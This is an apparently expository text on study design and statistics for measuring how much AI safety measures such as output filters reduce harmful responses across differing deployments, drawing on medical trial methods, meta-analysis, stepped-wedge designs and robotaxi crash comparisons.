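| Treatment conditions | The new filter at the vendor's default threshold plus each deployment's own protections, against those protections alone |
| Population | Risky requests to A, B and C, in the proportions in which users send them |
| Outcome | Whether the user saw a response that one named judge model classes as harmful |
| Intercurrent events | If an operator turns the filter off during the study, later requests still count in the filter group |
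| Summary | The difference in harmful responses per 1,000 risky requests |

An intercurrent event happens after treatment starts and either changes what the outcome means or prevents researchers from observing it. Under the rule in the table, researchers estimate the effect of giving operators the filter, whether or not they later abandon it. A vendor might prefer the effect of continuous use, which is a different estimand and usually larger.

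Writing the definition down also exposes disagreements within a research team. The stove trial's designers meant it to measure what the stove could achieve under controlled conditions. Checkley and colleagues asked 103 of its investigators to rate the design from 1 (ideal conditions) to 5 (everyday conditions), and the 35 who replied gave an average rating of 3.2. Investigators based in the four countries rated it closer to everyday conditions than those in central coordination did.

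### The weighted reduction

For a study with several sites and several versions of each condition, the average reduction is

R = Σₛ wₛ × ( Σₖ pₛₖ × mₛ(k) − Σⱼ qₛⱼ × mₛ(j) )

R is the overall reduction in harmful responses per 1,000 risky requests, and Σ means "add up over". Each site s has a weight wₛ, and the weights add up to 1. At site s, pₛₖ is the share of the comparison group that gets version k of the comparison condition, and qₛⱼ is the share of the filter group that gets version j of the safety measure. The shares in each group also add up to 1. The term mₛ( ) is the harm rate at site s under the version in brackets, so here *m* covers the comparison condition as well as the filter.

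Suppose Deployment B's supplier serves two releases of its model. In the comparison group, 70% of requests reach a newer release that lets through 50 harmful responses per 1,000, and 30% reach an older one that lets through 150. The first sum is 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 150 = 80, which is B's rate in the original example. In the filter group, 80% of requests pass through a strict threshold with a rate of 15 and 20% through a lax one with a rate of 40, so the second sum is 20. The reduction is therefore 60, but it depends on this mix of releases and thresholds. It would be 65 if the whole filter group used the strict threshold, and 40 if it all used the lax one. If the supplier retired the older release, the comparison group's rate would fall to 50, so a reduction of 60 would be impossible.

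VanderWeele and Hernán show that researchers can define an effect for a distribution of versions they specify in advance. In the formula, researchers would choose the shares *p* and *q*, for instance to represent what operators will use next year. VanderWeele and Hernán also describe settings in which researchers can safely ignore the versions. For example, if the strict and lax thresholds gave the same harm rate, the share of requests that went through each would not affect the result.

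The original example has one version of each condition per site, so every share equals 1 and the only choice left is the weights. Equal weights give each operator the same importance. For the alternative below, we suppose that A receives 80% of all risky requests, B 15% and C 5%.

| | Equal weights | Weights of 80, 15 and 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction against no protection | 176.7 | 187 |
| Reduction against current practice | 76.7 | 25 |

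The figure of 25 is 0.80 × 10 + 0.15 × 60 + 0.05 × 160. Moving weight towards A makes the reduction against current practice two-thirds smaller but the reduction against no protection slightly larger, because A already has the most protection. A vendor free to choose both the comparison and the weights could advertise anything from 25 to 187 from the same measurements.

Equal weights suit a trade body that wants to know what a typical member would gain. A public health agency cares about how much harm reaches people, so it would want to weight deployments by their requests. Those weights must be shares of risky requests, because the rates are per 1,000 risky requests. A homework app could have most of the country's conversations but very few of its dangerous ones. In the weighted sum, A, B and C contribute 8, 9 and 8 to the total of 25, so about a third of the harm prevented is in the deployment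 with a twentieth of the risky requests.

Both conditions must give each deployment the same weight in the average. If the comparison data came equally from the three deployments (an average rate of 100) but the filter data came in the proportions 80, 15 and 5 (an average of 13), the apparent reduction would be 87. Much of that would come from the difference between A's users and C's. Giraudeau and colleagues recommend randomising separately within each centre, which prevents this imbalance.

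### Absolute and relative reductions

Across the three deployments, the reduction against current practice ranges from 10 to 160 in absolute terms but only from 50 to 80% in relative terms. Medical researchers often pool relative effects because they tend to vary less between groups with different risks. The relative range is still wide in this example, and "the average relative reduction" can refer to two different calculations. The mean of the three percentages is 68.3% with equal weights and 55.3% with the request weights. The percentage fall in the average rate is 76.7% (from 100 to 23.3) with equal weights and 65.8% (from 38 to 13) with the request weights. Only the 65.8% figure is the share of all harmful responses that the filter would remove.

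Readers need a starting rate to use a relative effect. SUPPORT Summaries (2017), which condense medical reviews for decision-makers, report a relative effect of 1.5 for programmes that help people with HIV take their drugs, based on 1,633 people in 18 studies. They translate this into 60 people per 100 taking their drugs reliably, compared with 50 without a programme. The 1.5 must be an odds ratio, because multiplying odds of 50 to 50 by 1.5 gives 75 to 50, which is 60%. A reader who took it as a ratio of rates would expect 75 people per 100. In a clinic where 80% already took their drugs reliably, the same odds ratio would give about 86%, a gain of 6 points instead of 10.

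Relative effects also depend on whether researchers count successes or failures. *Effectiveness of Digital Health Interventions for Improving Antiretroviral Therapy Outcomes* reports the share of HIV patients whose treatment suppressed the virus. In the raw totals, that share rose from 63.9% under standard care to 69.8% in trials of text messages, and from 81.3% to 85.7% in trials of apps. Success rose by a larger proportion with text messages, but failure fell by a larger proportion with apps (about 23%, against 16%). Neither type of programme had a statistically clear effect, so these figures don't show which is better. The same reversal could occur with filters. Halving A's harmful responses from 20 to 10 per 1,000 raises its harmless responses by only 1%, from 980 to 990.

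Judge errors affect the absolute and relative reductions differently. If a judge detects only half of harmful responses, B's rates fall from 80 and 20 per 1,000 to 40 and 10. The absolute reduction halves to 30, while the relative reduction stays at 75%. If a judge instead wrongly flags 20 extra responses per 1,000 in both conditions, the rates rise to 100 and 40. The absolute reduction stays at 60, but the relative reduction falls to 60%. Publishing both rates lets readers check how either error would change the results.

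### Carrying the result to a fourth deployment

Suppose a public library runs Deployment D, a chatbot that gives 50 harmful responses per 1,000 risky requests. The library's managers read the study and want to know how the filter would affect their chatbot.

| Result they carry over | Forecast for D | What the forecast assumes |
|---|---|---|
| 76.7 fewer than current practice | Impossible, since D has only 50 to prevent | D resembles the average of the three operators |
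| 25 fewer than current practice | 25 fewer | D resembles the weighted mixture, which is mostly A |
| 176.7 fewer than no protection | 23 remain, so 27 fewer | D's rate without any protection is 200, and the filter leaves the equal-weight average |
| 187 fewer than no protection | 13 remain, so 37 fewer | D's rate without any protection is 200, and the filter leaves the weighted average |
| 50 to 75% fewer, as in A and B | 25 to 38 fewer | D's protections miss the kinds of response that A's and B's miss |

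The comparison with no protection transfers better than the equal-weight comparison with current practice, because all three deployments start from the same 200. However, the library has to subtract the effect of its existing protections, and the deployments' remaining rates vary from 10 to 40, so the library's gain could be anywhere in that range.

The forecasts in the table cluster around 30, but they could all be wrong. If D already has an older filter from the same vendor, the new one may catch nearly the same responses and lower the rate only from 50 to 45. Before applying any result, the library must measure its current rate on the study's requests with the study's judge. It must also know which protections produce that rate, how much they overlap with the filter, and which version of the filter it would run. It should also check that its users resemble those in the study, including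 in the languages they read.

To test a filter, the library could run a few thousand stored requests through its chatbot with the filter on and off, and it would then hardly need the average effect. It would still need an average effect for a warning or human review.

### How much the comparison group can matter

Research on HIV treatment provides evidence that differences in usual care can strongly affect trial results. Patients must take their drugs on schedule, and many trials have compared extra counselling with "standard care". *Identifying effective behavioural components of Intervention and Comparison group support*, a 2016 protocol by de Bruin, Viechtbauer and colleagues, describes how the team measured that care in earlier work. They asked each trial's investigators to complete a checklist of the support that most comparison patients had routinely received, then scored each comparison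 group on the number and type of techniques. The scores varied considerably and were the main predictor of how many comparison patients had successful treatment.

The group's 2009 analysis focused on the comparison patients. In 2010 the group extended the method to both arms of 20 trials and estimated that the best adherence care improved success rates by 55 percentage points. Counselling generally helped, but noticeably less where standard care was already good. Once the researchers allowed for standard care, the content of the counselling explained 78% of the variation in its effect on the amount of virus in the blood, and 28% of the variation in its effect on pill-taking. Twenty trials are few for such a model, so the 78% may be too high.

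Black, Eisma and colleagues (2020) tested the idea on more evidence in *Variability and effectiveness of comparator group interventions in smoking cessation trials*. They note that differences in usual care explained gaps of up to 34 percentage points between comparison groups in the HIV work. For smoking, they found 142 trials that had used a biochemical test to confirm whether people had quit, and asked the investigators for unpublished manuals and descriptions. They analysed 104 comparison groups with 23,706 people, counting the techniques used, such as setting a quitting goal or avoiding things that prompt smoking.

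The 28 groups labelled "usual care" received anywhere from 0 to 45 techniques. Across all 104 groups, each extra technique was associated with about 2% higher odds of quitting and medication with about 40% higher odds, and these increases multiply. The predicted quitting rate was 8% for a group with no support, 18% for one with 45 techniques, and 23% for one that also had medication. The 15-point gap between the lowest and highest rates is larger than the typical difference between a new programme and its comparison group. A new programme that helped 25% of people to quit would show a gain of 17 points over the weakest comparison but only 2 over the strongest.

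These are correlations between trials, and nobody randomly assigned which trials had generous comparison groups, so those trials may have differed in other ways. Black and colleagues adjusted for age, nicotine dependence and how each trial measured quitting. They also acknowledge that a simple count treats all techniques as equally effective. Techniques that people received only in writing showed no clear association with quitting, so the count probably overstates the value of written materials that contain many techniques.

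Kraiss, Viechtbauer and colleagues (2023) recalculated the results of 138 trials, with 56,729 people, as if every trial had used the same comparison (*Estimating the true effectiveness of smoking cessation interventions under variable comparator conditions*). They modelled the quitting rate in each arm from what its members received, then predicted how each programme would have compared with several standard alternatives. The table gives some of the resulting ratios of quitting rates. A ratio below 1 means the comparison did better.

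| New programme | Against no support | Against a doctor's brief advice | Against individual counselling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-help materials | 1.33 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| Counselling by a nurse or pharmacist | 1.76 | 1.23 | 0.89 |
| Group counselling by a psychologist | 2.06 | 1.43 | 1.03 |

These programmes had looked fairly similar in effectiveness in the published trials. Researchers tended to test elaborate programmes against elaborate comparisons and simple ones against almost nothing, which hid the advantage of the elaborate ones. AI vendors could unintentionally create the same illusion if sellers of costly review teams work mainly with well-protected banks and sellers of cheap filters work mainly with start-ups that have no protection.

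The recalculated ratios are predictions from a model that explained about 44% of the variation in quitting rates. Kraiss and colleagues based their intervals on the spread of predictions across trials, so the intervals probably understate the uncertainty in the model itself. The method also depends on information that papers often omit. The group's earlier work found about 70% more techniques in unpublished materials than in published ones.

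### Pooling and prediction

When researchers combine results from several sites or trials, the software usually sets the weights. A fixed-effect analysis assumes that the treatment has the same true effect everywhere, and gives more weight to more precise results. Suppose each deployment's test has 1,000 requests in each group. Deployment A has the lowest harm rates, so its estimate is the most precise and gets 68% of the weight. B gets 22% and C gets 10%. The pooled reduction is 36, compared with 76.7 for the typical operator and 25 for the typical request. It differs from both because its weights depend on the sampling error in each test, which is not a sensible measure of a deployment's importance.

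A random-effects analysis instead assumes that the true effect varies from site to site around a mean. It estimates the variance between sites (τ²), adds this to each site's sampling variance, and weights each site by the inverse of the total. Sites A, B and C differ so much that τ² is much larger than the sampling variances. The weights are therefore almost equal, and the pooled reduction is about 76, close to the equal-weight answer. A reader who wants the effect per request still has to apply the request weights separately.

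The confidence interval around a pooled mean describes uncertainty about the mean. An operator outside the study needs a prediction interval, which estimates where the effect at one new site would fall. It is the mean plus or minus *t* × √(τ² + SE²), where τ² is the variance in true effects between sites, SE is the standard error of the mean, and *t* is a multiplier that grows as the number of sites shrinks.

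Suppose a larger study covers ten deployments and finds a mean reduction of 60, with a standard error of 10 and a τ of 30. The multiplier is about 2.3. The confidence interval is 60 ± 23, or 37 to 83, so the filter clearly helps on average. The prediction interval is 60 ± 73, or −13 to 133, so the filter might do nothing in the next deployment or even slightly increase harmful responses. Testing more requests at the same ten sites would barely narrow the prediction interval, because most of its width comes from real differences between sites. Sites A, B and C alone are too few to forecast a fourth in this way. With three sites, the multiplier is at least 4.3, and the prediction interval runs from hundreds of extra harmful responses per 1,000 to more than 400 fewer. A reduction of 400 is impossible, since no deployment had more than 200 harmful responses per 1,000 to begin with.

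Prediction intervals also assume that the new site comes from the same population as the sites studied, so an interval based on operators who volunteered may not fit other operators.

### The false slope

Researchers might try to narrow the forecast by checking whether the filter prevents more harm where more harm exists. If they plot each site's reduction against the rate in its comparison group and fit a line, the line will tend to slope upwards even if the filter works equally well everywhere.

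When the reduction in harm is plotted against the comparison rate, the comparison rate appears on both axes, so sampling error can create a pattern. For example, a filter might cut harm from 80 to 20 at every site. If one site's comparison group records 90 by chance and another's records 70, while both filter groups record 20, the reductions are 70 and 50. The site with the higher comparison rate seems to have gained more, but the difference is entirely sampling error.

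If the true reduction is the same everywhere and the groups are independent, the expected slope is *v* / (σ² + *v*), where *v* is the sampling variance of the comparison rate and σ² is the true variance between sites. Suppose the sites' current rates average 80 with a standard deviation of 30, and the filter prevents exactly 20 at every site. With 1,000 requests in each comparison group, the false slope is about 0.07, which is too small to matter much. With 50 requests it is about 0.62, and researchers might wrongly conclude that the filter works best in poorly protected deployments.

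A slope can also be real without showing that a filter works better at some sites than at others. A filter that halves harm everywhere produces a larger absolute reduction where the rate of harm is higher, even though it is no better at catching harmful responses there.

The standard correction is to model the true rates in both conditions together, with their sampling errors, and estimate the relationship between those true rates. Black and colleagues and Kraiss and colleagues avoided the problem by predicting outcomes from the support that people received instead of from the comparison group's observed success. An easier remedy for AI testers is to measure each site's current rate on one random set of requests and estimate the filter's effect on a separate set, so that chance errors in the first set don't affect the second. Those errors will still flatten any real slope, but they won't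 create a false one.

### Variation between AI systems

Some AI evaluators have begun to separate the sources of variation in safety scores. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) consider an agency that must choose a chatbot for Norwegian public services, which have no suitable safety benchmark. Their tool gives a scenario to an auditor model, which questions the chatbot as a user would, and a judge model then grades the conversation. They ran combinations of chatbots, auditors and judges of different sizes ten times each, using eight Norwegian scenarios. Half the chatbots were ordinary models, and the other half were copies with their tendency to refuse removed.

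The choice of chatbot mattered most, with a partial η² of 0.52, followed by the auditor at 0.28 and the judge at 0.25. This statistic compares the variation due to each factor with the variation left unexplained, so the three figures can add up to more than 1. Gautam and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement between judges is about the general level of scores and so cancels out when the same judge scores two chatbots, though they did not measure how much cancels. Changing the auditor can also alter the difference between chatbots. So if each operator in a filter study used its own automated attacker, the reductions might differ because of the attackers.

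Gautam and colleagues used a single set of scenarios, and they explain that they would have needed many more sets to estimate how much the choice of scenarios matters. A filter study with only one or two operators has the same problem. Gautam and colleagues' analysis of variance also describes the particular models they tested. A multilevel model, with requests grouped within deployments, would treat the deployments as a sample from a larger population and estimate the τ needed for a prediction interval.

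They then used the tool to compare two real candidates, Borealis and Gemma 3. Which was safer depended on the type of scenario and on whether the agency looked at average scores or the rate of the most severe failures.

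## Study designs for deployments that differ

Replaying stored requests can't show the effect of a warning, a human reviewer or an account ban. To test these, researchers must give the measure to some users or products and withhold it from others over the same period. When deployments differ as much as A, B and C, it matters a great deal whether researchers randomise users or whole products. The examples below keep the filter's invented rates so readers can compare the designs.

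### Randomising users within each deployment

In the simplest design, each operator randomly chooses which of its users get the measure. Everyone else keeps the product's existing protections, so the comparison condition is that deployment's usual practice in the same weeks. Researchers compare A's users only with other users of A, so differences between deployments don't bias the comparison. The study gives a separate estimate for each deployment (10, 60 and 160 for the filter), and researchers can average these using weights that suit their question.

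Researchers should normally randomise users rather than requests. Someone who sees a warning may word later requests differently. If researchers randomised each request separately, those later requests would fall into both groups and blur the difference between them.

OpenAI launched its update for users in distress while it was also changing how it routed sensitive conversations. If it had kept a random group of users on the old model for a few weeks, with the same routing for everyone, comparing the two groups would have shown the effect of the training alone. But this would have left some distressed users with a model the company thought was worse, which is hard to justify for long.

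The design works only if the operator can switch the measure on for one user and off for another, and if one user's assignment doesn't affect anyone else. Human review often breaks the second condition, because reviewers who learn to spot a new kind of danger in one group will probably handle the other group better too. The condition can also fail because attackers share what works or because one person holds two accounts. Medical trials have a similar problem with families, and an Italian diabetes trial dealt with it by assigning everyone in a household to the same group.

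### What each site should add

Even when researchers randomize people within each site, they still have to decide what "the measure" consists of at sites with different starting conditions. In *A randomized trial to evaluate a complex, co-created, culture-sensitive intervention*, Bonvicini, Venturelli and colleagues (2025) planned to recruit 200 immigrants with type 2 diabetes at four Italian centres and help them with diet, exercise and taking their medicines. Usual care varied greatly between the centres. Florence already had a Chinese cultural mediator (someone who interprets and explains between patients and staff) once a week and offered appointments with a dietitian. Catanzaro had no mediators, and its nutrition department rarely saw diabetic patients.

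The researchers considered three options. The first two columns of this table are shortened from their work, and the last column applies the options to Deployments A, B and C.

| Option | What the researchers thought it could evaluate | AI version |
|---|---|---|
| The same intervention at every site | Nothing, because some sites already provide it | All three deployments get refusal training, a request filter and human review, which A already has |
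| The same addition at every site | The specific additions, compared with usual care | All three add the new output filter to their own protections |
| An addition in proportion to each site's existing care | The additions, and the method of choosing them | A adds specialist reviewers, B adds the output filter and C adds basic refusal training |

If deployment A already has the whole package, the package adds nothing there, which is a correct and useful finding for A. The study could still measure the package's effect in B and C, so the verdict of "nothing" on a uniform intervention seems too harsh. But an average over all three would combine A's zero with the effects in B and C, and readers who didn't know what A already had might conclude that the package was weak.

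The filter's reductions of 10, 60 and 160 come from a design that adds the same measure at every site. Bonvicini and colleagues object that such results transfer poorly because they depend on each site's starting point. They are right, but readers can partly correct for this if the study reports each site's existing protections and harm rate.

The researchers chose the third option. Each centre picked components that suited it from a common list. The researchers standardised each component's function but let its form vary, so "dietary counselling" could involve different staff and appointment lengths. In an AI study, "a person checks dangerous conversations" would be a function, and a rota of nurses or a contractor's night shift would be forms of it.

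The protocol is less clear about what the centres had to hold equal. Its table describes an increase proportional to existing care, which would give the most to the best-equipped centre. Elsewhere the aim is for every centre to make a similar additional effort, which would give each the same amount. Bonvicini and colleagues also admit that the same component often took much more effort at centres with only basic services. For AI deployments, a month of an engineer's time might produce a better threshold in A and a first filter in C. A regulator could learn from such a study what a month of safety work achieves, but a buyer could not use it to judge the filter.

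### Randomising whole deployments

Some measures can't be confined to half of a product's users. For example, a new training course for reviewers affects every conversation they see. Bonvicini and colleagues also found it hard to secure the full commitment of staff who must treat only half their patients the new way. In such cases, researchers can randomise whole sites, which statisticians call cluster randomisation. The comparison condition is usual practice at the other sites.

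*A health-system-embedded deprescribing intervention targeting patients and providers to prevent falls* (Balderson, Gray and colleagues, 2023) describes such a trial at 18 clinics in Washington State. The trial tests whether leaflets for older patients and advice for their doctors can reduce the use of drugs that make people fall. The team randomised clinics because doctors who work together would have shared the materials. It matched the clinics into nine pairs by location and size, then randomly chose one clinic in each pair to get the materials. When that clinic starts, the researchers begin counting falls at both clinics in the pair, so that the counts cover the same months. They never contact patients in the usual-care clinics, since even a questionnaire might change what people do.

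Their pilot study also exposed a problem that could easily arise in AI research. People who received a leaflet about opioids were more likely to refuse further mailings and the use of their health records. Because the groups would have lost different kinds of people, the researchers got permission to use records without individual consent. If an AI study let users opt out after seeing a warning, those with the most to hide might leave the warning group but not the comparison group, which would make the warning look more effective than it was.

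Cluster randomisation needs many sites. Suppose researchers randomly assign the new filter to one of sites A, B and C and use the other two as the comparison.

| Deployment that gets the filter | Its rate | Average rate of the other two | Apparent reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 140 | 130 |
| B | 20 | 110 | 90 |
| C | 40 | 50 | 10 |

The three possible results average 76.7, which is the right answer if every deployment counts equally, so the design is unbiased. But a study produces only one of these results, and it could be far from 76.7.

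A study with several sites needs 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ times as many requests as it would if the requests were independent, where *m* is the number of requests from each site. The intracluster correlation, ρ, is the share of the total variation in outcomes that lies between sites. If ρ is 0, the sites are alike and the study needs no extra requests. If ρ is 1, every request at a site has the same outcome, so a thousand requests from one site provide no more information than a single request.

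Suppose researchers want to detect a fall from 80 to 60 harmful responses per 1,000. With independent requests, they need about 2,550 in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. If each deployment contributes 500 requests and ρ is 0.01, that number is multiplied by 1 + 499 × 0.01, or about 6. Each group then needs about 15,300 requests, which means 31 deployments with the filter and 31 without. Collecting 5,000 requests from each deployment would reduce this only to 26 per group, and collecting more would not reduce it further. With only a handful of large AI developers, the industry may not have 52 suitable deployments.

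A ρ of 0.01 is also too low for deployments as different as A, B and C. Their ρ would be roughly 0.09, which would raise the factor to about 46. Researchers can recover some of the loss by pairing deployments with similar current rates, as Balderson and colleagues paired clinics. A smaller loss occurs when a study randomizes users but counts requests. With 20 requests per user and a ρ of 0.2 between users, the factor is 4.8.

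### Staggered introduction

When few deployments are available, researchers can use each one as its own comparison. In a stepped-wedge study, every deployment starts without the safety measure, and deployments then adopt it one after another in random order until all have it. The comparison condition at any point is usual practice at the deployments still waiting, plus each deployment's own record from before it adopted the measure.

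The next table shows four invented products, each adopting the filter at a different time. Figures are harmful responses per 1,000 risky requests, in bold when the filter is on. The filter prevents 30 in every product, and improvements to the model the products share remove another 5 each period.

| Product | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 100 | **65** | **60** | **55** | **50** |
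| X | 120 | 115 | **80** | **75** | **70** |
| Y | 90 | 85 | 80 | **45** | **40** |
| Z | 110 | 105 | 100 | 95 | **60** |

The ten figures with the filter average 60 and the ten without it average 100. The difference of 40 is too large because most of the figures with the filter come from later periods, when every product was safer anyway. The usual statistical model separates the two effects:

Yᵢⱼ = μ + αᵢ + βⱼ + θXᵢⱼ + error

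Yᵢⱼ is the harm rate in product *i* during period *j*, and μ is the overall starting level. The site effect αᵢ accounts for lasting differences in safety between products, and the period effect βⱼ accounts for changes over time that all products share. Xᵢⱼ is 1 once the product has the filter and 0 before, so θ is the filter's effect. Between periods 1 and 2, for example, W's rate falls by 35 while the other three each fall by 5. The difference is 30, and it is the same at the later steps.

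Operators may accept this design more readily than a permanent place in a control group, because everyone eventually gets the measure. It also suits a vendor whose team is too small to install the filter in more than one product at a time. But Z's users wait four periods for protection, even if researchers already have strong reason to think the measure works.

The model gives the right answer here because the invented data follow its three main assumptions. Time has to affect every product in the same way. If only Z's developer had changed models in period 3, the period effects could not have captured that change. The filter also has to have the same effect in every deployment, but it prevented 10 harmful responses in deployment A and 160 in deployment C. If the model uses the logarithm of the rate, θ measures a proportional reduction, which varied less across those deployments but still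 ranged from 50 to 80%.

The third assumption is that the effect starts at once and stays constant. Suppose attackers adapt, so that the filter prevents 30 harmful responses in the first period a product has it and only 20 in each later period. W's rate rises from 65 to 70 in period 3, while X's falls from 115 to 80. The model partly uses W's change to estimate what would have happened to X without the filter, and that comparison gives a reduction of 40 instead of 30. Researchers can avoid this error by comparing new adopters only with products still waiting for the filter. But no product is waiting by period 5, so they can't use that period's data to estimate the filter's effect without a further assumption.

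Four products also allow only 24 possible orders of adoption. The actual order would produce the most striking result of all 24 about 4% of the time by chance alone. A study with four products can therefore only just reach the conventional 5% standard of evidence, however many requests it analyses.

### Three arms

None of these designs shows whether users would be better off without the AI system. For that, researchers need three groups: people without the AI, people with the AI but not the safety measure, and people with both. They can randomise people to the three groups within each deployment, or randomise whole sites if there are enough of them.

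Suppose a health chatbot adds a warning that tells users when to see a doctor. The outcome is the share of people who make a dangerous decision about their symptoms, and each group has 1,000 people.

| Group | Dangerous decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 8% |
| Chatbot without the warning | 14% |
| Chatbot with the warning | 9% |

The warning prevents 5 dangerous decisions per 100 people, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 8. People using the chatbot with the warning still make 1 more dangerous decision per 100 than people with no AI. A trial of the chatbot with and without the warning would have shown the improvement but missed this remaining risk. Comparing the full product with no AI would have revealed the risk, but not whether the warning had reduced it.

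The remainder is also much harder to estimate precisely. Its interval runs from about −1.4 to 3.4 points, so the finished product could be slightly safer than no AI or noticeably more dangerous. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus one point would take about 6,000 people in each group. A trial sized only for the warning's effect will usually have too few people to estimate how much risk the product still adds.

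The group without AI causes the most problems in practice. Many people now have another chatbot on their phones, and if they use it during the trial, the comparison understates the effect of AI. For some products, it also isn't clear what people would do without AI. Someone without a companion app might call a friend, watch television or do something worse, and the trial's result depends on which. Giving one group an unprotected chatbot raises the ethical problem already described for weak comparison conditions, so this design suits laboratory tests and moderate harms better than it suits a crisis service.

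### Records from before the measure

Researchers without an untreated group can compare the deployment with its own past. The comparison condition is then usual practice during an earlier period, and the result is right only if nothing else that affects harm has changed. This assumption easily fails, as in the earlier example of B, where a model update accounted for half of an apparent drop of 60.

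A longer record can show whether harm was already falling before the filter launched. If B's monthly rates were 100, 90 and 80 before the filter and 20 afterwards, the trend predicts 70 for the fourth month, so the filter's effect would be nearer 50 than the full drop of 60. The projection can't account for another event in the same month as the launch. The FDA's guidance on control groups would restrict comparisons with outside or past patients to dramatic effects on diseases with a very predictable course. By that standard, a comparison with past rates might be acceptable for the filter in C if harm had stayed close to 200 for a year and fell to 40 overnight, but not for the filter in A, where harm fell from 20 to 10.

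Researchers can also use old records to work out the best and worst results a new system could have. Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026) developed a method for doing this with systems that advise people, such as alerts for judges or doctors, in *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*. They designed it mainly for updated models, since repeating a trial after every update is rarely feasible, but also showed that it works with records from before any AI was in use.

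For those records, the method relies on the following assumptions:

- A correct alert never leads to a worse outcome than no alert.
- A false alert never leads to a better outcome than no alert.
- When the system gives no alert, people act as they did before they had it.
- Every outcome lies between a known worst and best value.

In an invented example of the calculation, outcomes range from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and researchers run the new alert system on old cases to see what it would have flagged.

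| What the system would have done | Share of cases | Recorded average | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alert | 70% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Correct alert | 20% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1 |
| False alert | 10% | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| All cases | 100% | 0.685 | 0.605 | 0.805 |

The system could therefore improve the average outcome by up to 0.12 or worsen it by up to 0.08. Old records alone can put an upper bound on the damage a system might do, and a product team might learn from this that even the worst case is tolerable. But they can't prove that the system helps, because the interval will always include the recorded average, since a correct alert can only raise the result and a false alert can only lower it.

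Zhang and colleagues tested the method with data from an experiment that showed American judges a risk score before they set bail. They simulated how judges would respond to alerts, so they knew the true average outcome was about 0.70. When the system flagged only people at higher risk, the method used old records to estimate that the average was between 0.624 and 0.764, a range half as wide as the one from an earlier method by two of the same researchers. When the system flagged many more people, the range grew to between 0.349 and 0.803. The simulated judges followed most of the method's assumptions by design, so the results show that the calculation works but not that real judges behave this way.

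A deployment could use the method for a tool that flags conversations to its reviewers. This would require knowing which past conversations were actually dangerous, including those that nobody flagged. The table's assumption that harm stays the same in conversations the tool doesn't flag is the weakest one here. Reviewers who come to rely on the tool may read those conversations less carefully than before, and harm could then rise.

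### The human process as the comparison

MARIA, a framework from Australia's national science agency, compares an AI system with the process it replaces without requiring anyone to know the right answers. Chen and colleagues explain that the answers may be unknowable, take years to emerge or cost too much to establish, and that an organisation may prefer not to find out how well its staff perform.

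The framework replaces correctness with three kinds of comparison. Predictability is how stable a system's output is when testers repeat or reword the same input. Capability covers benchmark performance and practical results such as speed and agreement with human reviewers. Interaction dominance is how well a system does in scored contests between the systems, such as attempts to persuade each other. One system counts as better only if it is no worse on any chosen dimension and better on at least one. Otherwise the two are incomparable. This will probably be common, since a new system is often faster but worse in some other way.

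Chen and colleagues applied part of the framework to an organisation that assesses written applications. Two people score each application from 1 to 5 on several criteria. If their weighted totals differ by more than a set amount, such as one point, a third person decides. The proposal was to replace one of the first two reviewers with a language model. The researchers had the model score each application ten times and gave it reworded and reordered versions as well.

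The human reviewers and the model each scored consistently but at different levels, and the model was slightly more sensitive to wording. The model agreed with the reviewers less often than they agreed with one another. Replacing a reviewer with the model changed how often a third person had to step in, and may have shifted results mildly in favour of large suppliers. The paper gives no figures for any of these findings.

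Some of the measures are also ambiguous. Suppose two people would give an application 3.8 and 3.5, and the model ranks applications exactly as people do but always scores them a point lower. Replacing the 3.5 with the model's 2.5 would bring in a third reviewer, even though the rankings are the same. Measuring consistency, by contrast, can miss a real bias, because a reviewer who always favours large companies is perfectly consistent.

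The comparison also assumes that the human process is acceptably safe. Chen and colleagues admit that organisations often accept such a process because it has caused no major failure or because nothing better exists. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping team, uses a government tender-evaluation system as its case study. It points out that many of the systems against which developers now compare AI were never formally certified. The MARIA case also assumes that the model brings no new kind of risk large enough to overwhelm existing safeguards, yet its findings include hidden instructions in an application that could manipulate the model. Human reviewers provide no baseline for that risk, so testers have to measure it directly.

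### Driverless cars and human drivers

Comparisons between AI systems and people are most developed for driving. Nobody randomises journeys between robotaxis and human drivers, so researchers compare crash rates per mile and try to make the miles comparable.

The adjustment starts by weighting human crash rates to match where the robotaxis drive. In a hypothetical city, human drivers have 2 crashes per million miles on motorways and 6 on ordinary streets. They do 60% of their driving on motorways, so their overall rate is 3.6. A robotaxi service that does only 10% of its driving on motorways should be compared with 0.10 × 2 + 0.90 × 6, or 5.6, which is the rate human drivers would have on its mix of roads. If the robotaxis have 2.8 crashes per million miles, their rate is 50% below this adjusted human rate, but only 22% below the unadjusted one. Researchers can apply the same weighting to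 districts or times of day if they have human crashes and mileage for each category.

Studies that compare robotaxis with human drivers must count crashes the same way for both, which is difficult. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), about half of all crashes between human drivers are never reported to the police. Robotaxi companies have had to report far smaller incidents to the federal government, at one time including a scraped underside. IIHS, a research body funded by American insurers, therefore read the companies' reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, which were 22% of the 736 crashes.

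Waymo, the largest robotaxi operator in these data, had 64 of those crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. Its rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same places and years. It was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven little. The overall figure therefore depends on where the company sends its cars. The full paper, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), was still a preprint when IIHS announced it.

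The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) covers 56.7 million driverless miles and eleven groups of crash types. Its benchmarks combine police-reported crashes with the states' mileage figures. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions. An earlier comparison by Kusano and colleagues, over 7.1 million miles, found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55% fewer police-reported crashes. Waymo researchers wrote both papers. The IIHS study is independent, but it covers less than a third of the 170.7 million driverless miles that Waymo had counted by the end of 2025.

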